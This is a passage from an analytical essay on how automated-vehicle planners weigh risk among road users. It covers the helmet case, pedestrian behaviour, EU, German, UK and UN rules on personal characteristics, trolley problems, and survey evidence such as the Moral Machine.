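The weights calculated so far treat all cyclists alike. A planner with good cameras could distinguish between them by helmet use, age or how carefully they ride, which would make its injury estimates more accurate. But using helmets or careful riding would penalise people for protecting themselves, and using age would decide who gets hurt on the basis of a trait that nobody chose.

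### The helmet case

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes an autonomous car that is about to crash and can swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The choice makes little difference to the people in the car, but the rider without a helmet would probably die if hit. A car that minimises harm should therefore hit the rider with the helmet. Lin objects that this penalises a responsible decision and might encourage some riders to stop wearing helmets.

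*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gets the same result from a formula equivalent to the expected-harm rule. Goodall thinks many people would find this unfair, because "those who paid for safety are targeted".

An article in Zócalo Public Square cites an NHTSA report that helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%. Suppose a rider without a helmet has a 0.50 chance of dying in the collision and a helmet lowers this to 0.35. Over 100 such crashes, 35 riders die if the car always hits the one with the helmet, and 50 die if it always hits the one without. The two choices are equal under the headcount rule, because each collision involves one rider.

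A vulnerability weight adds to the helmeted rider's disadvantage if it depends on how easily each individual is injured. Suppose that one path has a 0.016 probability of hitting the helmeted rider and another has a 0.010 probability of hitting the bareheaded one. The expected deaths are 0.0056 and 0.0050, so a car following the expected-harm rule takes the path towards the bareheaded rider. A weight of 1.25 on the bareheaded rider raises that path's score to 0.00625, and the car takes the path towards the helmeted rider instead, even though it has more expected deaths. A single weight for all motorcyclists would not change the car's choice, because it would multiply both scores equally.

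### Would riders take their helmets off?

In a forced choice of this kind, a helmet really does put its wearer in more danger. The following table gives one rider's chance of death under the expected-harm rule, if the car chooses at random whenever the two riders are equally protected:

| | Other rider has a helmet | Other rider is bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| This rider has a helmet | 0.175 | 0.35 |
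| This rider is bareheaded | 0 | 0.25 |

Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. But if neither wears one, each has a 0.25 chance of dying, compared with 0.175 if both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In a forced choice, wearing a helmet raises a rider's chance of death by 0.10 or 0.175, depending on the other rider. In the rider's other serious crashes, it lowers the chance by 0.15. Riding without a helmet would therefore be safer overall only if forced choices were about as common as all those other crashes, and they are surely far rarer.

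A planner could also take helmets into account in ordinary traffic and leave helmeted riders slightly less room on every pass. Even then, the helmet would be worth wearing unless it raised the rider's probability of a collision by more than 43%.

Lin's claim about incentives is a conjecture about how riders might respond. A motorcyclist writing in Zócalo Public Square makes a similar one, saying that they might stop wearing a helmet if they knew that cars would aim for riders who wore one. Neither offers data on what riders do. People sometimes react more to how frightening a story is than to how likely it is, so a widely reported policy of hitting helmeted riders could still discourage some riders from wearing helmets.

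### Well-built cars and seat belts

Lin applies the same reasoning to cars. A vehicle designed to spare other people should hit a Volvo, known for its safety, rather than a Ford Pinto, known for exploding on impact. Lin compares such a rule to a targeting algorithm and suggests that it might reduce Volvo sales. Volvo owners have done nothing wrong, and may care about safety or need a large car for a large family.

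Seat belts raise the same problem. The injury model of Wang, Zhou and colleagues takes account of belts and airbags when predicting a driver's injuries. If a planner using this model had to hit one of two otherwise identical cars, it would choose the one whose driver was wearing a belt.

Lin's objection is persuasive about protection that endangers no one else, such as a helmet, a seat belt or a Volvo's crumple zones, but much less persuasive about the Volvo's weight. A heavy vehicle protects its driver partly by putting people in the other car in more danger, as in the earlier head-on crash with a pickup. If a rule that steered towards heavy vehicles discouraged some people from buying them, everyone else on the road would be safer.

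### Ignoring a person's protection

A rule can avoid penalising helmets by giving every motorcyclist the same estimated harm. If half of them wear helmets, the average chance of death in the example is 0.425. The two riders then have equal scores, so the car can choose at random. Choosing at random leads to 7.5 more deaths per 100 forced choices than always hitting the helmeted rider. In a readers' poll reported in Open Roboethics' *Results*, respondents preferred a random choice in the helmet case. The poll is weak evidence of public opinion, but it suggests that some non-specialists share Lin's and Goodall's discomfort.

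If planners use the average vulnerability of all motorcyclists, each rider keeps the whole benefit of wearing a helmet, because one rider's choice doesn't noticeably change the average. If helmets became more common, the average would fall and planners would give all motorcyclists slightly less room.

Goodall's own proposal needs broad categories for the same reason. Goodall suggests that automated vehicles should start with a few widely accepted rules, including that injuries are preferable to deaths and that "vulnerable users should be protected foremost". The second rule would protect the bareheaded rider first if it were applied to individuals, and Goodall thinks many would call that unfair. It treats both riders alike if it is applied to motorcyclists as a group.

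A rule that uses broad categories still penalises some people for being better protected. Someone who switches from cycling to driving becomes harder to injure, so the expected-harm rule shifts some risk onto them. This seems acceptable, since the car also makes them more dangerous to others.

A rule can also ignore only the protection that people have chosen, but the designer must then decide what to assume in its place. Assuming that no motorcyclist wears a helmet overstates the harm to a helmeted rider by 43%, which has the same effect as giving that rider a vulnerability weight of 1.43 when the alternative is to hit a car. Assuming that every motorcyclist wears one understates the harm to a rider without a helmet by 30%. Using the average harm for all motorcyclists still overstates the first and understates the second, but by less.

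It is also hard to say which protection people have chosen, because safer cars usually cost more. In the earlier example with five people in the other car, each had a 0.05 chance of serious injury in a collision because the car was old and light. If the planner ignored this and used the 0.02 from the first example, the scores would be 0.00034 for position A and 0.00024 for position B, so the planner would move towards the old car. Over a million passes, that would cause 420 serious injuries instead of 400. The people in the old car would suffer the extra injuries, and they may not have been able to afford a safer one.

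A designer who doesn't want to put more risk on Volvo owners must accept more injuries in old cars. The case for considering a car's age and size is stronger than for considering whether a motorcyclist wears a helmet, because cars pass one another constantly, while a vehicle will almost never have to choose which of two motorcyclists to hit.

Forced choices are rare, so the helmet effect would hardly change anyone's behaviour, which is one argument for accepting it. But that doesn't help a helmeted rider whom the car does hit. The same rarity means that ignoring helmets would lead to very few extra deaths, and it would avoid an outcome that many people would find unfair.

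### Pedestrians who step out

Riders decide whether to wear a helmet before a trip, while pedestrians can respond to automated cars from one moment to the next. If the cars always stop, pedestrians can step out in front of them at almost no risk, and the cars might make little progress on a busy street.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) turns this conflict into a game. Participants make 20 crossings around a self-driving vehicle that moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second. They must walk from tile to tile, which slows them by about the same factor as the vehicle. If a participant's safety is at risk, the experimenters abort the crossing and count the participant as "dead". They then shorten the starting distance if the pedestrian won and lengthen it if the pedestrian lost. This is a sensible way to find out how aggressively people will cross to save time,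 but a collision at that speed would be little more than a nudge, so the game can't reproduce the fear of being run over.

Studies in virtual reality can use realistic speeds, and their results differ. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) sorted sessions from Toronto and Newcastle into risk profiles, from risk-accepting to highly cautious. Risky, high-urgency profiles were more common in Newcastle when all the vehicles were automated than when humans drove them all, but there was no significant difference in Toronto.

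Automated trucks seem to make people more careful. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), 54 participants crossed a multi-lane road without traffic lights. They felt more at risk near automated trucks and crossed more cautiously. But their caution towards the truck did not make the whole crossing safe, because the trucks also hid vehicles in the far lane, which made those vehicles more dangerous.

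Earlier findings are also mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual reality experiment in Leeds in which 20 participants were less likely to cross if they thought the vehicle was automated. Trust in automated vehicles had no significant effect on their decisions. In a Chinese online survey of 589 people, however, people with more trust were more willing to cross.

The Leeds experiment also found that the time gap and whether the vehicle yielded mattered most. This makes it plausible that automated cars would make pedestrians careless, because people would learn from experience which cars yield. A single session can't show what they would learn from months around cars that always yield. The evidence so far neither establishes this effect nor rules it out.

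### Discounting harm to careless people

A designer could try to deter careless crossing by counting harm to careless people for less, as the Munich planner's responsibility term already does.

Such a discount would be a poor deterrent. Suppose a pedestrian who steps out has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit, and the discount doubles this chance by making the car brake slightly later. Nobody on the pavement could notice the difference, but over a million such crossings the discount would add about ten collisions. A horn is more likely to change people's behaviour because they can hear it, and it doesn't hurt them.

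The discount would also penalise people who have done nothing seriously wrong. A planner can measure a pedestrian's position and speed, but it can't determine whether they looked the wrong way, are running from an attacker or had to walk around a van parked on the pavement. A child who chases a ball into the road looks as careless as an adult who chooses not to wait. To exempt children, the software would have to estimate age, a personal characteristic whose use official rules restrict. Dutch courts can give children full compensation because they decide after the crash, with time to establish who was hurt and why, while a planner may have a second or less.

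Discounting harm to careless people can even reverse the choice in the helmet case. Lin notes that some people might want the car to hit the bareheaded rider for being reckless, and replies that this is a judgement about justice, not harm. In the example, assigning the bareheaded rider a responsibility of more than 0.30 for not wearing a helmet would bring that rider's score below 0.35. The car would then hit the bareheaded rider, and 50 people would die in 100 such crashes instead of 35. Death is far too severe a penalty for riding without a helmet.

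Drunkenness makes someone both easier to injure and more responsible. Goodall quotes the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one in the same crash. An expected-harm rule with perfect information would therefore count a risk to the drunk driver twice as heavily, and a responsibility of 0.5 would exactly cancel this. According to the same figures, a driver travelling alone is 14% more likely to die than one with a passenger, whose body adds mass to the car. A planner that uses category averages does not have to consider who is drunk or alone, as it would if it used every fact that predicts injury.

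### Age in the estimate and age in the weight

Lin opens with an autonomous car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. Some people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her. Lin replies that this would be discrimination, and cites the example of the engineers' association IEEE, which commits its members to treating people fairly regardless of age, gender, disability and other traits. Lin is also uneasy about choosing at random, because that means deciding between lives without deliberation.

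In Lin's case, whichever person the car hits would certainly die, so the expected-harm rule ranks the two equally if every death counts the same. Age could affect the decision only through a weight, or through a measure of harm that counts the years of life lost. At lower speeds, age also changes the injury estimate. By the earlier formula, a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h has a 20% chance of serious injury at age 30 and a 44% chance at age 70. A car following a rule that uses these figures would hit the younger person, while a car following one that counts years of life lost might well hit the older.

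If the rule ignored age and chose at random, 100 forced choices between these two people would cause about 32 serious injuries. If the rule were always to hit the 30-year-old, there would be 20. Using age would therefore prevent about 12 serious injuries, but younger people would suffer all of those that remained.

A person's characteristics can also affect the probability of a collision. Someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs ten seconds to cross a seven-metre road, and someone who walks twice as fast needs five. A planner that assumed everyone walked at the faster speed would endanger people with a disability that slows them down. A planner can avoid this by measuring each person's speed, without working out the reason for it. A ban on all use of personal differences would make little sense here, so it matters exactly what the official rules prohibit.

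### The wording of the German and EU rules

Rule 9 of Germany's Ethics Commission, which also contains the clause on uninvolved parties, has the broadest wording. In unavoidable accidents, it strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and gives age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples. On a natural reading, this rules out age-dependent injury estimates as well as age-dependent weights, because frail bones are part of a person's physical constitution. Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another.

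Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If every option would harm human life, the system must not weight people further by personal characteristics. The Act does not ban offsetting victims against one another, so it neither forbids nor requires a planner to count how many people each path endangers. A 2022 decree adds that the vehicle must not put its occupants' protection above that of people outside it.

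The EU has very similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains three relevant requirements for emergencies:

- If there is an unavoidable alternative risk to human life, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".
- Protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protection of human life inside it.
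- The vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved.

These requirements are still current. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, changing some definitions and tests and adding an annex on automated parking, but it did not change Annex II.

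The clause about people inside and outside the vehicle prohibits a manufacturer from putting its passengers first. It allows a planner to weight harms to both groups equally or to give more weight to harms to people outside, such as pedestrians.

The requirement on vulnerability is weaker than the other two because it uses "should" where they use "shall". It also doesn't specify how the vehicle should take account of vulnerability. An expected-harm rule with separate injury curves for pedestrians and car occupants already does so and needs no further weight. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, an article from a Slovak law faculty, overstates the regulation when it says that the system must give priority to the vulnerability of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

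It is less clear whether an injury estimate may depend on age. In a choice between the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old, an age-specific injury curve has the same effect as a weight of 2.2 on the older person's risk. A designer could argue that the curve predicts harm and is not a "weighting", but if regulators accepted this, a manufacturer could get around the ban by moving age from one part of the formula to another. It would be safer to read the clause as covering both the curve and the weight, at least in emergencies.

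### British principles and the UN regulation

In Britain, by contrast, the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles, none of which forbids weighting by personal characteristics. Under Principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. Principle 7 mentions pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and also children, older adults and disabled people.

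The British draft gives age and disability as reasons for care, while the German and EU rules forbid weighting by personal characteristics. The two are compatible where care means slowing down, which the German and EU rules allow. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British insurance brokers' association (BIBA, 2026).

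UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, covering vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. The draft's general standard, quoted in the British consultation, is a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". This standard alone doesn't determine how to weigh one person against another, because two planners could be equally safe overall and still distribute the remaining risk differently.

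### Is "pedestrian" a personal characteristic?

Being a pedestrian is better read as a situation than as a personal characteristic. If it were a personal characteristic, the EU regulation would contradict itself, because it would require vehicles to take account of vulnerability while forbidding the most obvious way to do so. The same woman may walk at eight, ride a bus at ten past and drive in the evening, and the estimated harm to her in a collision changes each time, although her age and sex do not.

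On this reading, the EU clause would be compatible with both the valence factors of Poszler and colleagues and Recommendation 5 of the European expert group, since they distinguish people by how they are travelling. It would not be compatible with the example ranking by Evans, de Moura and colleagues, which depends partly on age.

A helmet counts as part of a person's situation because the rider can take it off, so a ban on using personal characteristics still allows a planner to take helmets into account. A regulator that wants to prevent this needs a separate rule.

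Wheelchair use is harder to classify because it is a way of travelling but often also reflects a disability. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users alongside cyclists and pedestrians as road users that a vehicle might have to detect, but many wheelchair users can't choose to walk instead. A planner can use measurements of the wheelchair, such as its height and speed, to predict movement and injury. A weight that applied only to wheelchair users would be much harder to reconcile with the ban.

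### Slowing down near children

A planner that slows down near a school treats children differently, but hardly anyone would call this discrimination. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h lowers the risk to the children and to every adult crossing the same road, and the main drawback is a longer journey. But a car that swerves away from a child and into an adult protects the child by endangering the adult.

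A useful test is whether the planner raises someone else's risk because of who they are. Slowing down usually passes, unless a vehicle close behind might hit the car. Moving away from a child and towards an elderly cyclist fails, even if the added risk is tiny.

The EU clause on personal characteristics might not cover that last case, because it applies only when an alternative risk to human life is unavoidable. A car that passes between a child and an elderly cyclist could usually wait. A planner could ignore age in emergencies, as the regulation requires, and still leave children a little more room at older people's expense on every trip. Britain's Principle 6 applies to ordinary driving too, but it's not clear that "group of road users" includes age groups. The consultation's examples are cyclists and pedestrians.

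A planner can also protect children without identifying them, by assuming that anyone on foot might be as easy to injure as the most fragile person likely to be there. The EU's new rules for automated parking use a similar idea. The manufacturer must specify the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the vehicle must use that person to set its safe distance from everyone. In a car park, where these systems are limited to 30 km/h and the vehicle can simply stop, this extra caution only adds time.

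On a street with other traffic, assuming that every pedestrian is 70 can put other people at risk. The planner would use the formula's 44% chance of serious injury for a 70-year-old, which overstates the harm to a pedestrian of average age, whose chance is 26%. When the alternative is to hit a car, this has the same effect as a vulnerability weight of about 1.7. A designer who wants that much extra protection for pedestrians should defend it openly as a weight and keep the injury estimate accurate.

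## Trolley cases compared with everyday risk

Lin's choice between two motorcyclists and Kauppinen's car beside the park are variants of the trolley problem. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 with a runaway tram heading for five workmen. The driver can save them by steering onto another track, where the tram will kill one workman. In versions for automated vehicles, software replaces the driver. In Goodall's example, a child runs into the road near a tunnel and the car can't stop in time. It must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

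### What a trolley case fixes in advance

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case as one in which the vehicle has two options and can predict the outcome of each with certainty, each option distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither satisfies everyone. In most published cases, the vehicle also kills everyone it hits.

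In the earlier formulas, these assumptions set pᵢ to 1 for each person on the chosen path and 0 for everyone else, and hᵢ to 1 for everyone. N(x) and H(x) then both equal the number of people on the path, so the headcount rule and the expected-harm rule always agree. A pedestrian is as easy to kill as a driver with a seat belt and an airbag, and the vehicle's speed makes no difference. The main variables left are the number of people and any labels the case gives them, such as "child" or "cyclist".

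### Adding injury severity

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a car with two occupants that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians, braking in both cases. If everyone involved dies, the options are equal. But at an impact speed of 40 km/h, the earlier injury formulas give each pedestrian a 26% chance of serious injury and each occupant a 5% chance. Hitting the pedestrians would cause about 0.52 serious injuries on average, and hitting the barrier about 0.10.

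Severity can also reverse a choice that looks obvious in a trolley case. Suppose the car carries five people and there is only one pedestrian. The expected numbers of serious injuries are:

| Impact speed | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 40 km/h | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 56 km/h | 0.52 | 1.04 |

If either collision is assumed to be fatal, minimising harm means hitting the pedestrian at any speed, because this causes one death instead of five. With realistic injury risks, minimising expected harm means hitting the barrier at 30 km/h and the pedestrian at 56 km/h. At 40 km/h, the expected harms are too close for the injury estimates to show which option is less harmful.

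The trolley version also exaggerates the vulnerability weight needed to protect the pedestrian. If either choice is certain to kill the people it puts at risk, the weight must be more than 5 for the car to hit the barrier instead. At 56 km/h it must be just over 2, and at 30 km/h no weight is needed. People who reject a large weight in a trolley case may therefore not object to how a car with a small weight, or none, would treat pedestrians in practice.

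### Adding probability

A real vehicle has to act on uncertain detections and predictions. In one of Goodall's examples, the software estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Staying in the lane therefore carries a 63% chance that she will be in front of the car, while moving over carries a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the way. To compare the two options, the software must also estimate how badly each collision would hurt people.

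Uncertainty also makes compromises possible. Goodall suggests that the car near the tunnel could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, in case the child moves far enough to survive. A trolley case does not allow this, because the tram must take one track or the other.

Some philosophers think trolley cases are a poor guide to risky choices because their outcomes are certain. Keeling quotes Nyholm and Smids, who call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes. In three online studies with 1,011 Americans, Krügel and Uhl tested whether people's judgements change when a case includes risk. In the standard trolley case, 92% would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% would still sacrifice the one.

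Krügel and Uhl then raised the group's chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%, and support for sacrificing the single person fell gradually. At 80%, the expected number of deaths is one on either track, and 49% of participants would still divert the trolley. We would expect such an even split if people were counting expected deaths. But expected deaths alone can't explain the gradual decline before 80%. With a 50% chance of escape, staying on course still leads to 2.5 expected deaths rather than one, so anyone minimising expected deaths would divert the trolley.

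In another study, an empty automated car had to endanger either one road worker or five as the road narrowed. The chance of an accident was 1% for the single worker and between 0.2% and 1% for the group. Participants' answers were almost the same as in the trolley cases with much higher probabilities. This is fairly good evidence that adding risk does not suddenly change how people judge such cases. But the study doesn't show how they would judge differences in vulnerability, because its cases didn't include any.

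### Adding repetition

One encounter with a small risk usually harms nobody, but a fleet of vehicles has millions of such encounters. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) describes a "statistical trolley" problem, in which a design choice determines who gets hurt over many crashes even if no single crash involves a dilemma. Its example is the bull bar, a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the people inside but makes collisions worse for pedestrians.

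Suppose, using invented numbers, that fitting bull bars to a fleet prevents 10 serious injuries to occupants a year and causes 15 to pedestrians. An investigator might be unable to tell whether the bar caused any particular pedestrian's injury. The fleet's records would still show that injuries had shifted from occupants to pedestrians, and that shift would result from someone's decision to fit the bars. The choice of lane position shifts risk in the same way, as the earlier passing examples showed.

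Comparing everyday risk with a trolley case is useful because it shows that somebody makes the choice, even if a car never faces a dilemma. But the comparison can hide how injuries happen. Krügel and Uhl object that treating everyday traffic as a trolley problem repeated a million times neglects the trade-off between the probability of a collision and its severity. A planner can make collisions with cyclists less frequent by leaving more room, or less harmful by slowing down, and a count of the victims doesn't distinguish between the two.

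Because everyday risks recur, policies for handling them can also be judged from the ex ante view, which evaluates a policy by people's prospects. Trolley cases exclude this view because they identify the victims from the start. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* defends the ex ante view with the example of a traveller who flies because flying is safer than going by boat. The choice is prudent even if the plane crashes.

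### The option of slowing down

Vehicles in ordinary traffic can usually wait, and the main loss is time. Goodall cites US government figures from 2015 that value an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30 and the prevention of one death at $9.4 million. On those figures, a five-second wait behind a cyclist costs a lone passenger about two cents, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than two in a billion. If ten people have to wait, the threshold is 20 in a billion.

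In most cases, a cautious pass can therefore be justified without a vulnerability weight, because protecting the cyclist causes a short delay rather than an injury to someone else. Goodall warns against using monetary values of life, such as $9.4 million, when death is nearly certain. These values are meant for choosing between safety improvements, and paying that amount does not entitle anyone to kill.

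### Whether cars will face dilemmas

Keeling reports an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that trolley cases assume both that a collision is unavoidable and that the vehicle has enough control to choose whom to hit, which are rarely true together. A car moving slowly enough to have that control can generally stop, and it probably loses the control at speeds where it can't stop.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of tyres. Davnall argues that, given how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for steering is unavailable for braking.

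Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 10 m away, and its tyres can produce an acceleration of at most 8 m/s². If it uses all its grip to brake, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it uses 5 m/s² to steer, it has √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², left for braking, and hits whatever is 10 m away on its new path at about 30 km/h. By the earlier formula, a pedestrian's chance of serious injury is about 8% at 21 km/h and 15% at 30 km/h. Swerving from one pedestrian into another would therefore nearly double the expected harm.

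The result changes if the people on the two paths are not equally vulnerable. An occupant whose car hits a wall at 30 km/h has a 1.9% chance of a serious injury, compared with 8% for the pedestrian. A car with one passenger should therefore swerve if it can determine that it would hit only a wall. Davnall's rule is more convincing for a car that can't identify what is beside it.

Himmelreich thinks that extreme situations distract from the harder questions in mundane ones, such as how a car should approach a crosswalk. A city or society has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone who uses its streets. On this view, the right kind of answer is a compromise that people with different values can accept, rather than a philosopher's judgement about a trolley case.

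Goodall also worries that trolley cases could harm research. Because they are easy to dismiss as unrealistic, critics may conclude that automated vehicles raise no ethical questions at all, even though every lane position and following distance carries some risk for someone. Goodall recommends calculating these risks openly, so that investigators can trace why a vehicle behaved as it did and adjust the numbers.

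### What trolley cases can still test

Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. The ideal gas law assumes particles without size, which no real gas has, but it still predicts how the pressure of many real gases changes with temperature. Similarly, a simplified case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider and saving the crowd, or it could brake and let the pedestrians die. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters, and a designer who adopts the expected-harm rule needs to explain why the rule should not apply here.

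Keeling also answers the objection about risk by arguing that trolley cases help with the part of an expected-harm calculation that probabilities can't settle, which is how bad an outcome is. Keeling gives up the more ambitious idea that software could take a trolley case as input and look up whom to hit, because a real car can't be certain how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive.

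This defence applies well to the question of an extra weight. Because every collision in a trolley case is fatal, a cyclist is no easier to kill than anyone else. This is a serious defect for estimating harm, but an advantage for testing whether people would favour a cyclist for reasons other than vulnerability. Trolley cases can therefore provide evidence about a bonus for creating little danger, but not about a weight that depends on how easily people are injured.

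In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) use the early trolley literature against a popular argument by Gogoll and Müller for minimising harm. The argument starts from self-interest. If owners could choose their cars' settings, each would choose maximum protection for themselves, and everyone would end up worse off than if all cars minimised total harm. Since nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash, Gogoll and Müller assume that every position is equally likely. A rational person would then want a law that makes all cars minimise harm.

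Hübner and White compare this with John Harris's "survival lottery". In Harris's imaginary society, whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person to save them. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, so the same reasoning from self-interest would support it, but most people find it unacceptable. Hübner and White conclude that a crash rule must distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, and should limit what a car may do to the uninvolved.

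The objection to using an uninvolved person to rescue someone else is strong when a car swerves onto the pavement to save its passengers, but much weaker in ordinary passing. When an automated car drives between a cyclist and another car, both are already beside it, and it imposes some risk on each wherever it drives. Neither is an uninvolved person being used to rescue the other. Gogoll and Müller's assumption of equal chances is a more serious weakness here, because people who never travel by car can't end up in every role.

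### Recommendation 6

The European expert group tried to avoid writing separate rules for dilemmas. In Recommendation 6, Bonnefon and colleagues define a dilemma as a situation in which the vehicle will inevitably harm someone and its behaviour will determine whom. Policymakers may accept whatever the vehicle does in a dilemma if its behaviour results from the principles it always follows for distributing risk, including those in Recommendation 5. The vehicle must have followed these principles throughout the events leading to the crash, and there must have been no reasonable earlier action that would have prevented the dilemma.

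They treat dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management" because selecting a particular individual to hit may be legally and morally impermissible, the outcomes are often very uncertain, and it may be hard to tell when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma.

This approach avoids a sudden change of policy in the last second before a crash, and its condition about earlier actions gives manufacturers a reason to make their vehicles slow down in time. But a general rule can still produce an objectionable choice in an emergency. A planner that follows the expected-harm rule on every trip would hit Lin's helmeted motorcyclist, even though no one programmed it to target helmets. Manufacturers should therefore test their planners on trolley cases, even if they never write rules for those cases. Bonnefon and colleagues also recommend reviewing real dilemmas afterwards and updating the software, which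 would help catch such results.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of trolley cases for vehicles is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Awad and colleagues published in 2018. According to Krügel's doctoral thesis, it collected almost 40 million judgements from people in 233 countries. In each session, participants saw 13 accidents and chose which of two groups the car should spare. The scenarios differed in nine factors, including age, sex, number of people and whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and the consequences were always certain.

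Respondents worldwide strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones. The strength of these preferences varied between groups of countries. For example, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere.

The experiment is historically important for its scale, but critics have questioned how designers should use its results. Krügel lists several objections, including that participants had little experience of automated vehicles, that a survey collects preferences without the arguments for them, and that popular preferences can be racist or otherwise immoral. Participants also chose to visit the website, so their answers may not represent their countries' populations. A car that acted in an emergency on the preference for younger people would break the German and EU rules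 on personal characteristics.

### Surveys that include risk

De Melo and colleagues reintroduced injury risk into the choice between a driver and five pedestrians. Participants in the US imagined themselves as the driver of a car and programmed it to hit either a wall or the pedestrians. The researchers told them each side's chance of serious injury or death.

In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same chance of injury, between 10% and 90%. Fewer participants chose the wall as this chance rose. The expected-harm rule would select the wall every time, since it puts one person at risk instead of five. Participants therefore seem to have given their own safety more weight when the danger to them was greater.

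In the second experiment, 276 people saw nine combinations of the two risks, which varied separately. They chose the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher and less often when their own risk was higher. This is the clearest evidence from these surveys that people consider both the chance of injury and the number of people, as the expected-harm rule does.

In the third experiment, 111 people stated how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before they chose the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. De Melo and colleagues interpret this to mean that people will sacrifice themselves even when their own risk is higher than the pedestrians'. With five pedestrians, however, a driver following the expected-harm rule would switch to the wall once the pedestrians' risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's. A driver facing a 90% risk should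 switch at 18%, so a threshold of 50% would be below the driver's risk and still favour the driver considerably. The averages are also hard to interpret because they include people who always chose the wall as thresholds of 0 and people who never did as thresholds of 100.

The fourth experiment, with 200 people, showed that such preferences shift easily. Participants were more likely to choose the wall after reading that most people in earlier studies had chosen it than after reading that few had.

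Krügel and Uhl's German survey, in which people positioned a car between two other road users, comes closer to ordinary driving. Participants left more room beside the car with more people in it, even though this raised the overall chance of a collision. They still did so when they had to imagine themselves as passengers in the automated car, and their answers did not differ significantly from those given without that instruction.

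In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found that participants approved of cars that sacrifice passengers for the greater good, but would rather ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs. Krügel and Uhl found more generosity, and suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. Krügel and Uhl's participants had nothing at stake, though, so they might be less generous when buying a car. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their generosity, because 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up study knew that the middle position was the safest for them.

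The same survey suggested the small bonus for cyclists discussed earlier. According to the fitted trends, participants gave a cyclist about 3 more of the slider's 99 steps than they gave a lone driver in the same place when the other car held one person, and about 9 more when it held five. But neither regression term for the cyclist was statistically significant by itself, so the size of any bonus remains very uncertain.

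### What experts recommend for ordinary driving

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video in which an automated car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the passenger will be late for an important meeting if the car slows down.

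The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about traffic rules when strict compliance would undermine other important values. They also mentioned efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. One pointed out that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move, and another wanted extra room around vulnerable road users.

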